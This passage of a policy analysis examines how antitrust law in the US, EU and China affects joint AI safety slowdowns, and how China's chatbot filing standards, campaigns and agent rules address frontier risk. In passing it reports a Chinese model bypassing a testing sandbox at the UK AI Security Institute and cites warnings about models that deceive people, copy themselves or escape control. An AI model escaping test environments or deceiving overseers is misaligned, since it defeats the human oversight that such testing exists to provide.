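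Sharing safety information usually carries less antitrust risk. Two developers can compare their tests for biological weapons knowledge, or tell each other how someone got around their safeguards, and each still decides for itself what to sell and when. The risk rises when they also exchange prices or planned release dates. A company that knows its rival will release nothing before June can compete less hard until then, even without an agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) adds that a developer might infer such information just from testing a rival's unreleased model.

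Competition law also affects whether companies keep an agreement. Courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so if one developer broke an unlawful pact and released early, the others could not sue. They would also take a legal risk if they punished it themselves, for example by jointly cutting it off from shared research. A government that protected the pact from antitrust law could solve both problems. This is the best reason to think antitrust relief could make a safety promise more credible.

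*AI & Antitrust* (2021), an early account of the problem by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, examined proposed forms of cooperation between AI companies, mainly under EU law. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett described a specific scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and other developers pause work on similar models. They resume once they have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett proposed four ways to organise the scheme, and Felstead assessed each under American law.

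| How developers pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| They sign a contract to pause together | Considerable, because a court may see an illegal limit on output |
| Each signs with the same auditor, and all pause if one model fails | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help |
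| A law or regulation requires the pause | None |

### A three-month delay under American law

Suppose five developers that supply most of the market agree not to release, for three months, any model that can break into computer networks without human help. They want the time to improve their safeguards. Each would wait if the others did, but none wants to wait alone.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute of 1890, makes every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade" illegal. Courts treat some agreements, including price-fixing and limits on output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it benefits it.

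The five developers would want a court to apply the rule of reason. They could cite the Supreme Court's 1984 decision on college football broadcasts, which declined to apply the *per se* rule because sports teams must agree on some restraints to have a product. The comparison is weak, since an AI developer can sell a model without its rivals' consent. The decision is also not very encouraging for the developers, because the college sports association that had limited the broadcasts lost even without the *per se* rule.

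Even under the rule of reason, the developers might not be able to use their main argument, that they delayed the model to prevent cyberattacks. It is similar to an argument the Supreme Court rejected in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from competing on price, claiming that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court ruled against the society, explaining that the rule of reason is about an agreement's effect on competition and does not let companies argue that competition itself is bad for the public.

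Some lawyers are more optimistic. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition. He thinks they are protected by the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which permits a restriction that is secondary to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary for it. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies made their legal position harder by calling for a slowdown, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols with later releases as a side effect. On this advice, the five developers should agree on a shared testing programme and accept whatever delay the testing causes.

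The American government also has several ways to protect an agreement from antitrust challenges. The weakest is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge their plan. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces antitrust law, can issue a similar advisory opinion. Neither stops customers or state governments from suing.

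The National Cooperative Research and Production Act can give a research joint venture somewhat more protection. Courts judge the venture under the rule of reason, and if it has notified the authorities, it pays only customers' actual losses when it loses a case, rather than the usual three times that amount. However, the Act excludes agreements that restrict the sale of the participants' products, so it would probably cover the five developers' joint tests but not the delay. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's advice to companies, similarly concludes that existing safe harbours give only partial protection.

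The strongest protection short of a new law comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950. If the president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence, the government can sponsor a "voluntary agreement" between companies. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Companies that follow the procedure then have a defence against antitrust claims, including claims by customers. The government used this power in 2020 to let competing suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic. A president who considered the new models a threat to national defence could try to protect the three-month delay in the same way.

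Informal encouragement from officials would not protect companies from US antitrust law. In the 1930s, American oil companies bought surplus gasoline to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that tacit approval from government employees gave them no immunity.

### The same delay in Europe and China

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and specifically mentions limits on production and technical development. Its third paragraph exempts an agreement that meets four conditions:

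1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. The restriction is indispensable to achieving that benefit.
4. The companies still compete over a substantial part of the market.

The developers could make a reasonable case on the first two conditions if customers got safer models after three months. To meet the third, they would need evidence that none of them would have waited alone. For the fourth, they could point out that they still competed on price and on every other model. Since 2004 companies have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies, and to prove that it does if someone challenges them.

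In two European cases, the outcome depended largely on what the companies agreed to withhold. In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission allowed washing-machine makers to agree to stop producing their least efficient machines, because customers would save on electricity and pollution would fall. But it later fined carmakers that had worked together on cleaning exhaust gases and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Clubic puts the fine at about $1 billion. The five developers' agreement falls between these cases, because the developers would withhold a more capable product to make it safer.

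Companies can't count on much sympathy from the European Commission. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that the Commission's competition chief sees rivalry between AI companies as a protection against risk. Encouragement from a national government wouldn't help either, because EU courts excuse anticompetitive conduct only when the law left companies no choice.

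China's Anti-Monopoly Law is broadly similar. Article 17 bans agreements between competitors that limit output or sales, or that restrict the development of new technology or products, so the three-month delay would probably breach it. Article 20 exempts agreements made for certain purposes, including improving technology, setting common standards, and serving the public interest in areas such as environmental protection and disaster relief. The list doesn't mention AI safety, but the public-interest areas are only examples, so AI safety could qualify. The companies would also have to prove that consumers shared the benefit and that the delay did not severely restrict competition. The second condition would be hard to prove because the five developers supply most of the market.

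Article 21 forbids trade associations from organising their members to make prohibited agreements. The AIIA, the industry alliance through which companies signed the 2024 pledge, would therefore risk breaking this rule if it arranged the delay. Another part of the law forbids government bodies from abusing their powers to make companies enter such agreements.

Official encouragement is not itself a defence against an antitrust charge in China. Under the rules of the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), the competition authority, companies that prove officials forced them into an agreement may receive a lighter penalty, so encouragement alone can hardly remove the penalty. The law lets the State Council, China's cabinet, create further exemptions, but the Council doesn't appear to have created one for AI developers.

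| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal shelter for the delay | Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Exemption under Article 101(3) | Exemption under Article 20 |
| Informal official encouragement | No defence | No defence | No defence |
| Who can bring a case | Justice Department, FTC, states, customers | Commission, national authorities, customers | SAMR, customers, public prosecutors |
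| Main financial penalty | Three times customers' losses | Fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover | Fine of 1% to 10% of the previous year's sales |

The written rules give Chinese developers no obvious advantage. They could still be better off in practice, because SAMR answers to the same leadership that guides industry and might choose not to challenge an agreement the leadership favours.

### The warning to polysilicon producers

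A recent case from the solar industry is a good test of this possibility. In mid-2025 China's leaders began a campaign against what they call "involution", competition so fierce that companies weaken each other with price cuts. In July MIIT, the ministry that oversees the drafters of the AI pledges, summoned solar manufacturers and urged them to retire outdated capacity. Makers of polysilicon, the refined silicon used in solar panels, had far more capacity than they could use.

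In December several large producers and the industry's trade association set up a company with capital of 3 billion yuan (about $426 million) to coordinate cuts, according to pv magazine's *China's first polysilicon consolidation steps unlikely to move prices in Q1* (2025). Under the full plan, the six largest producers would raise about $7 billion to buy and shut down roughly a third of the country's production.

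On 6 January 2026, SAMR called the six producers and the association to a closed meeting in Beijing and warned them about monopoly risks (pv magazine, *China's competition regulator halts $7 billion plan to consolidate polysilicon industry*, 2026). By then, coordinated production cuts had helped push polysilicon prices to a 20-month high. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, reports that SAMR had received a growing number of complaints that producers were using "industry self-discipline" as a cover for raising prices together. Chinese industry bodies use the same term for their pacts on AI agents.

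According to TaiyangNews' *China Warns Polysilicon Firms Over Monopoly Risks*, SAMR barred the companies from making agreements on capacity, output, sales or prices, and gave them until 20 January to explain how they would correct their conduct. An industry source quoted in OPIS's *China Solar Faces Regulatory Reset With Halt to Coordinated Controls* called this a "policy reversal", but industry sources in pv magazine's *Compliance premiums lift global polysilicon prices* say that SAMR did not want to end self-discipline, only to keep it within the law.

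The reports rest largely on unnamed sources and a memo about the meeting, but Trivium China says several reputable sources have confirmed the memo's contents. The reports describe a warning and mention no fine. They are good evidence that companies can take part in a state campaign and still get into trouble with the competition authority. They are weaker evidence about AI, because the polysilicon plan raised a price that thousands of buyers could see. SAMR might well tolerate a short delay to a dangerous model, especially if China's leaders wanted it. But a developer deciding whether to join a pact could not safely assume that SAMR would tolerate the delay just because a ministry's institute had drafted the text.

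State guidance has helped Chinese companies more in an American court. In 2005 American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing prices and limiting exports, and China's commerce ministry told the court that it had required them to coordinate. The companies lost at trial, and it took until 2021 for an appeals court to dismiss the case out of respect for Chinese law, which it found had required the conduct. The defence depended on that finding, and companies that had signed a voluntary AI pledge would find it very hard to show that they had been compelled.

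### How much the obstacle matters in the West

Western developers already share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that they had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats to them, and worrying capabilities. Felstead notes that few details of how the agreement works are public. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's publicly released models that year. No competition authority appears to have challenged either arrangement.

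It is harder to know how much cooperation the law has prevented. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. In 2024, Anthropic asked the American government for guidance on what companies may do together. That December, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 but had issued none by the summer, according to *The "Safety" Cartel*, a newsletter piece by aicentral. Felstead thinks most safety cooperation would probably survive a court challenge, but that uncertainty could still deter companies.

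An agreement to slow down is different, and whether antitrust law allows one became a practical question in September 2026. In the essay that China's commerce ministry rejected, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the American government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind said publicly the same day that they agreed. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed an antitrust suit in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the four companies agreed to slow down together, and don't object to any company doing so on its own.

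The suit may well fail. Praising a rival's essay is not a commitment to delay anything, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that companies do not break the law merely by acting alike. But the suit shows why a favorable letter from the Justice Department would not remove the antitrust risk.

A hypothetical example illustrates the possible losses. Suppose the five developers have 50 million subscribers paying $20 a month, and a court finds that the three-month delay made the subscriptions worth 5% less. Subscribers paid $3 billion over those months, so they lost $150 million, and tripled damages would be $450 million. The largest developers could afford that, but years of litigation would add to the cost, and a court could order any one of the five to pay the whole sum.

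Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies approached both Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, said that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so. These positions are compatible, because the talks appeared to concern safety cooperation in general and not an agreement to slow development, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

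American officials have shown little interest in an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He suspects they want protection from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who was then running the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for safety work and invited developers to bring him specific concerns, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though several wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards.

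In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a narrower measure, the bill that Schnabel and Crane support. It would give developers a defence in antitrust cases if they worked together in good faith only to address certain security risks. Sen. Schiff's office (2026) justifies the bill in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* partly by accusing China of copying American models on an industrial scale. Bloomberg reported that the bill also covers loss of control and cyber and biological threats. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, developers would have to prove their good faith, and the attorney general could still ask a court to stop them.

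The bill would clearly help developers who share information about threats, but whether it would protect a joint three-month delay is much less certain. Its supporters reportedly got it into the annual defence bill, but Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that Congress was still working on that bill in late November. Neither Congress nor the agencies appear to have granted any relief by then.

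### An advantage that nobody seems to have used

In the West, antitrust law is a real obstacle to a joint slowdown but only a small one to sharing tests and warnings. The published Chinese pledges contain no joint slowdown, and no company's duties under them depend on what other companies do. American companies could therefore sign the same text with little antitrust risk.

The Seoul commitments go further without creating an antitrust problem, because each company's promise to stop covers only its own models. That makes them closest to the voluntary version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, which Felstead considers low-risk. The companies made this promise, the most demanding on either side, without an antitrust waiver.

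Chinese developers could have agreed on limits in private, and outsiders might never find out. There is no public evidence that they have, and officials who put development first would be unlikely to encourage such an agreement.

China does have one example of many companies holding back a product at the same time, when they waited for the CAC's rules on generative AI in 2023. But they were waiting for a regulator and did not need to agree with each other, so the delay raised no issue under competition law. American companies could wait just as lawfully if Congress gave a regulator the power to delay releases. China already has such a regulator, and developers have reason to fear it whether or not they have signed a pledge.

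## What the Chinese state enforces

Chinese developers know that the CAC, the regulator that made them wait in 2023, can keep a product off the market. This power makes their safety promises more credible only if officials look for the dangers those promises cover and act when they find them. So far officials have acted mainly on illegal content, fraud, missing labels and harm to children. No public record appears to show a Chinese company losing anything for skipping a frontier-risk test or breaking a voluntary pledge.

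### How a chatbot reaches the public

When a company wants to offer its own model to the Chinese public as a chatbot, its main duty comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator if a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Officials read this broadly enough to cover almost any general chatbot. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the company must show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects people's rights, deals fairly in business, and is adequately transparent and reliable.

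The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), gives the company the details. SAMR and the Standardization Administration of China issued it, and it took effect in November 2025. The T means "recommended", so departing from the standard isn't illegal in itself. But it is meant to support filing, and a company that ignored it would struggle to show that its model was ready.

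The company first checks its training data. It samples each source before collecting from it, and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". Reviewers later check at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and at least 96% must pass. The company also compiles a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and updates it every week. It then tests the model's answers.

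| What the test checks | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers are clean |
| Model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last test covers China's political system, culture, history and national heroes, so a chatbot that refuses to talk about China will fail. The company has to teach it acceptable answers. This may be why the Zhipu and DeepSeek models praised government policy instead of declining to answer when Colville asked them about Uyghur culture.

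The company sends its assessment to the provincial office of the CAC, along with its keywords, test questions and terms of service. Officials there test the chatbot and pass the application to the national office, which decides. The process can take months. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model only has to register locally. The CAC publishes the names of services that complete filing, 346 by the end of March 2025, but it does not publish their test results or the names of services it turned away.

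### The 31 risks

The standard sorts the risks into five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copied work, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
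| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy, danger to someone's health | 20 |
| Unreliability in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

All 31 are risks of training data and generated content, and none is a frontier risk. An official could interpret some of them broadly. Bomb-making instructions, for example, might count as promoting terrorism, endangering someone's health, or other content that the law prohibits. But the company doesn't have to write any questions about pathogens or a model resisting shutdown. The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, 850 of them on the first two groups, and the company chooses how to distribute the other 870.

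The pass mark would also be a poor safeguard against frontier risk. Suppose the company voluntarily included requests for help with a pathogen, and a sample of 1,000 questions contained 20 of them. A model that helped with all 20 and answered everything else safely would score 98% on the main test, well above the required 90%. Regulators can tolerate a chatbot that occasionally insults someone, but a single useful answer about biological weapons could be enough to help the wrong person carry out an attack.

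Colville, writing for the China Media Project, describes sample questions that one of the bodies behind the standard helped to create. They treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power and public artwork as a possible form of terrorism and extremism. Sellers marketed them as a supplement to the standard, so they are not official policy, but they suggest what a cautious company would prepare for.

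An earlier version came closer to addressing frontier risk. In February 2024 TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published a technical document with the same 31 risks. In its general provisions, TC260 also told companies to pay attention to long-term dangers, including models that deceive people or copy themselves, and the use of AI to make malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these. The requirements in the 2025 standard omit this passage, although they do include checking models for hidden backdoors and guarding against malicious inputs.

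James Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful about the standard. They accept that Chinese rules mainly target content and security, not catastrophes, but see its numerical thresholds as evidence that regulators are willing to set measurable safety requirements. They want regulators to add tests for catastrophic risks. The filing system would make this easier, since developers already submit test results before launch. But these tests would be much harder to design than content tests, because it takes a specialist to judge whether an answer would really help someone grow a virus, while almost anyone can tell whether an answer insults an ethnic group.

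Even the existing requirements may be hard to enforce. In a note to their English version, translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology question whether officials can enforce the stricter ones when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

### Inspections, campaigns and penalties

After launch, officials can inspect the service and ask the company to explain its training data and algorithms. If the chatbot produces illegal content, the company must stop it, correct the model and report the problem. Under the Interim Measures, officials can warn the company, criticize it publicly, order it to correct a violation and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

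Fines come from other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Under a revision in force since January 2026, it allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) if a company fails to deal with prohibited content and the consequences are especially serious. Alibaba or ByteDance could easily afford that, so they have more to fear from a suspension. The revision also added a passage on monitoring and assessing AI risks, but it describes what the state should do and gives developers no new duty to test their models.

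The CAC also runs campaigns against particular abuses. In April 2025 it began a three-month one against the misuse of AI. The targets of the first phase included services that had skipped filing, apps that digitally undress people, copies of faces and voices made without consent, and missing labels on AI-generated content. The second phase targeted rumours, pornography, impersonation and networks of automated accounts.

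In June 2025 the CAC reported that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content and acted against about 3,700 accounts. Tse cites the 3,500 products to show that China takes AI safety seriously. They include mini-programs, small apps that run inside platforms such as WeChat, so the number is weak evidence of how regulators treat a leading developer. In February 2026 the CAC reported action against more than 13,000 accounts in another sweep, mainly over unlabelled AI-generated content.

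Individual cases also tend to be about content. In 2024 a district office of the CAC in Chongqing warned the operator of an AI writing website that had generated prohibited information, and made it suspend the writing tool for 15 days. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted two developers of Alien Chat, a companion app, of producing obscene material for profit. The court sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to 18 months, and both appealed. Few Western developers have faced comparable penalties for what a chatbot wrote.

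No Chinese regulator is known to have penalised a developer because its model could help with weapons or escape control, or because the developer had not tested for these risks. There is also no known penalty for breaking the AI Safety Commitments (2024) or the Commitments Framework (2025). Officials could have acted without making it public. They often summon companies for private talks, local offices don't publicise every decision, and a model that never passes filing may never be released.

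The rules are better evidence than the absence of cases. A company that skips a test for biological risk breaks no provision of the Interim Measures or the standard, and breaking a pledge is not an offence in itself. To punish the company, officials would have to find some other violation. They could probably find one if they badly wanted to, because Chinese national security law is broad, but a developer has little reason to expect them to. So *w* in the earlier formula, the chance that officials punish a breach they know about, is very low for frontier promises.

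### What filing does not cover

The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. The Hangzhou company could therefore use its model internally for months before filing, or offer it only to customers abroad without filing at all. The exemption for services abroad is important to any foreign government considering whether Chinese filing protects its own citizens.

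A model can attack other computers or be stolen during internal use, before its developer releases it. A different set of rules partly covers this stage. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, describes measures that MIIT and nine other institutions issued in April 2026. The measures require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before work proceeds. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by experts.

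These measures are binding and cover research that filing does not. However, the committee reviewing a project may belong to the company proposing it. A company can also send the review to an outside service centre, and the final text bars one centre from conducting both reviews of the same project. It is too early to tell how strict the reviews will be, because state-affiliated institutes are still preparing the standards for them.

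The rules apply less clearly to open weights. The standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through "interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc.", and a file that anyone can download may not count as a service. Anyone in China who builds a public chatbot from the weights must file or register, but publishing the weights alone does not seem to trigger that duty. Most leading Chinese developers also run chatbots, so officials will usually see some version of their models. But officials learn little from the filing tests about what people could do with the weights after removing the safeguards.

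AI Safety in China summarises a paper by Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University, who find that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open-source models or track how they spread. They don't think these models urgently need regulation yet, but they want a permanent assessment centre in case capabilities jump. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reached a similar judgment about version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that criminals could turn open models into malicious ones but proposed only to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws spread.

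China has since issued new export controls on AI. An October 2026 headline in *AI Safety in China* describes them as "not the end of open weight".

### New rules on agents and loss of control

Supporters reply that officials are paying more attention to frontier risk. This argument became stronger in 2026, when China started work on binding requirements for AI agents.

| Measure | What it adds | Whom it binds |
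|---|---|---|
| Agent policy, 8 May 2026 | Names "operational loss of control" as a risk | Guides officials; no penalties of its own |
| Mandatory agent standard, in drafting since July 2026 | Security requirements for public agents | Will bind providers once in force |
| CAC official's warning, 1 September 2026 | Vigilance about models that escape their test environments | Nobody |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, 14 September 2026 | Advice on agents; a warning about self-improving AI | Nobody directly |

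The May policy requires developers to get better at detecting improper behaviour by an agent, intervening, blocking it and recovering afterwards, according to the Reuters report in The Standard. Reuters calls these requirements "rules", but Mondaq's legal commentary *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* more accurately classes the text as a policy document. Chinese ministries use such documents to tell officials and industry what to work towards, and need further rules before they can punish anyone.

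Those further rules will depend on where people use an agent. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that high-risk sectors such as health care and public safety will face mandatory standards, filing and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves. Regulating by sector makes sense for an agent that might give a patient the wrong medicine, but it works less well for frontier risk, because an office assistant in a low-risk sector could run on a model that is very good at breaking into computers.

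The planned mandatory standard for AI agents is the most promising of the four measures. In July 2026 the industry newspaper 人民邮电报 reported, in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026), that China's standards authority had formally begun work on it under the CAC's supervision. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, is leading the drafting with an electronics standards institute and the national computer emergency response centre. The standard will give regulators a legal basis for testing agents and deciding which may enter the market. Chinese law forbids companies to sell products or provide services that fail a mandatory standard, so this one could have the force that the pledges lack.

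The newspaper lists leaked information, uncontrolled permissions, misused tools and agents that depart from their users' intentions. The last three overlap with what Western researchers mean by loss of control, though on a smaller scale. The announcement doesn't mention biological weapons. The standard will apply only to agents for the public, which again leaves out internal use. A mandatory standard usually takes a year or more to write, and no finished text appears to have been published by late 2026. In October, DoNews' *AI智能体标准立项，安全治理从模型走向接口协议* (2026) reported that MIIT had also consulted on industry standards for AI safety governance and for connecting agents to other software.

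Officials have responded quickly to AI agents that are already causing problems. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a user's computer, spread rapidly in China in early 2026. MIIT's vulnerability database issued a warning in February, the emergency response centre followed in March, and the Ministry of State Security published a safety guide. Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks* reports that another national database recorded 111 OpenClaw vulnerabilities in two weeks that April. The agencies mostly warned and advised users, which is reasonable when thousands of people have installed free software. But this doesn't show how they would treat a major developer that refused to fix a dangerous model.

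TC260 published Framework 3.0 under the CAC's guidance, according to the regulator's own announcement (网信中国's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns in its preface that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that humans might be unable to foresee or control its speed and direction. The framework also includes an appendix on managing the risks of agents. On state television, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng acknowledged that the framework is not mandatory but called it a yardstick for regulators to measure companies against (央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Companies that want good relations with the CAC will probably read it carefully.

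But the CAC is not yet well equipped to use this yardstick. 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, as saying that China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak model safeguards. The report is meant to promote the framework, which makes this admission more believable. A regulator that cannot routinely test a model's safeguards will struggle to tell whether a company has kept a promise about them.

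In a speech on 1 September, Wang Lihong warned about models that escape their test environments, but the speech created no duties. The problem was a real one for Chinese companies, because in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had bypassed a testing sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute. The reports in The Standard and in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* mention no response from Chinese regulators, although they may have spoken to Moonshot privately. Later in September, China's state security minister wrote mainly about the danger that American models pose to Chinese infrastructure. Fear of foreign models may lead China to improve its defences without testing Chinese models more strictly.

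In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should always remain under human control. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments, identifies the speech as his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. It cautions that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Even so, officials at every level pay attention when Xi adopts a term, so a regulator will now find it easier to propose tests for loss of control.

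### Growth as the "first priority"

Framework 3.0 opens its chapter on principles by giving development and safety equal weight. The same sentence calls innovation and development the "first priority" and makes preventing risks the starting point and goal. An official could quote it to justify either delaying a model's release or speeding it up. A foreign ministry spokesman kept to the equal emphasis when he presented the framework's recommendations to reporters, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

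The targets for growth are more specific. The May agent policy helps carry out "AI Plus", the State Council's programme to spread AI through the economy, and identifies 19 uses for agents, according to Xinhua. City News Service reports that the policy aims for 70% adoption across major industries by 2027 and encourages the state to buy agents. The CAC, the NDRC and MIIT, which issued the policy, are therefore responsible for both spreading agents and restraining them. If strict testing slowed adoption, all three could miss the 2027 adoption target, while the accidents that testing prevented would be much harder to count.

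The rules on AI companions show how the state balances these aims. The CAC published a draft in December 2025 and issued the final version with four other agencies in April 2026, effective 15 July. The draft covered all humanlike AI, but the final rules cover only services that provide continuous emotional interaction, and they exempt tutoring bots and office assistants. The draft also required a person to take over the conversation when a user was at risk of suicide, while the final version calls for "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact.

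The agencies tightened the rules for children at the same time. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or family members, must provide separate modes for different age groups, and need a parent's consent for users under 14. AI Safety in China had predicted that officials would drop requirements that companies would struggle to apply at scale. A human takeover would need trained staff day and night, so the change may reflect practical difficulty more than indifference. The CAC also dropped a requirement to guarantee the accuracy of training data and a fine of up to 100,000 yuan from its 2023 rules on generative AI before issuing them.

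In both cases the state softened its demands but still passed binding rules, which voluntary pledges cannot provide. The companion rules also suggest that officials will accept commercial costs when the victims are easy to identify and the public cares about them. Frontier risk does not yet have easily identifiable victims or public concern for them. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that advanced AI might escape human control but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term (AI Safety in China).

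A national AI law could strengthen China's regulation of frontier risk. Two groups of Chinese legal scholars who have drafted model laws now call for safeguards against extreme risks, and a foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that China was accelerating research on AI legislation. But articles in state media argued in April 2026 that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law, partly because it would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology. Until a law or mandatory standard requires tests for frontier risk, a Chinese developer that skips them has much less to fear from the CAC than one whose chatbot contradicts the government's position on Taiwan.

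## What Chinese developers did after signing

Chinese developers had little reason to fear punishment over frontier risk, so they could largely decide for themselves how much of their pledge to carry out. Most signatories disclosed something about their safety work within about seven months. They published very few test results, and none of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments appears to have published the safety framework it promised. The best evidence of change came in August 2026, when Z.ai (Zhipu's current name abroad) held back the weights of a new model for two weeks because the model had become unexpectedly good at finding security flaws.

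### Eighteen companies describe their safety work

Seventeen companies signed the AI Safety Commitments (2024) in December 2024. By January 2026, CAICT counted 22 signatories. In its research report that month, CAICT said that 18 companies had disclosed in July 2025 what they were doing under the pledge's six points, and it showed a website set up for these disclosures.

CAICT counts 43 practices across 18 companies, an average of 2.4 each. They include how companies organise their safety teams, set risk baselines, run red-team tests and respond to emergencies. If each practice addressed only one of the pledge's six points, the companies would have had to report at least 108 practices to cover every point, so the 43 would cover at most 40% of the pledge. The true coverage may be higher, because one practice can address several points. CAICT also calls the 43 practices "typical", so it may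 have picked them from a longer list.

Most of the practices CAICT mentions are methods. A company can explain how its red team works without revealing whether the team got past the model's safeguards. CAICT's summary contains no test results and doesn't attribute any of the 43 practices to a particular company.

The speed of the response is more impressive. Most signatories answered CAICT's request for progress reports, although the pledge has no penalty for not responding. The pledge is the most likely explanation, since the disclosures followed its six headings and no law required that format. But CAICT is an institute under the industry ministry, and few large Chinese companies would want to ignore its request.

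Elsewhere in the report, CAICT does name companies. It cites Alibaba as an example of setting basic limits, because the company defined requirements for personal information, content security, model security and intellectual property throughout a product's life. Tencent built a scanner that looks for vulnerabilities in 30 kinds of AI software components. iFlytek, best known for speech recognition, audits its code and attacks its own training platform to find flaws such as unauthorised access. This work is useful and fits the pledge's points on data and infrastructure.

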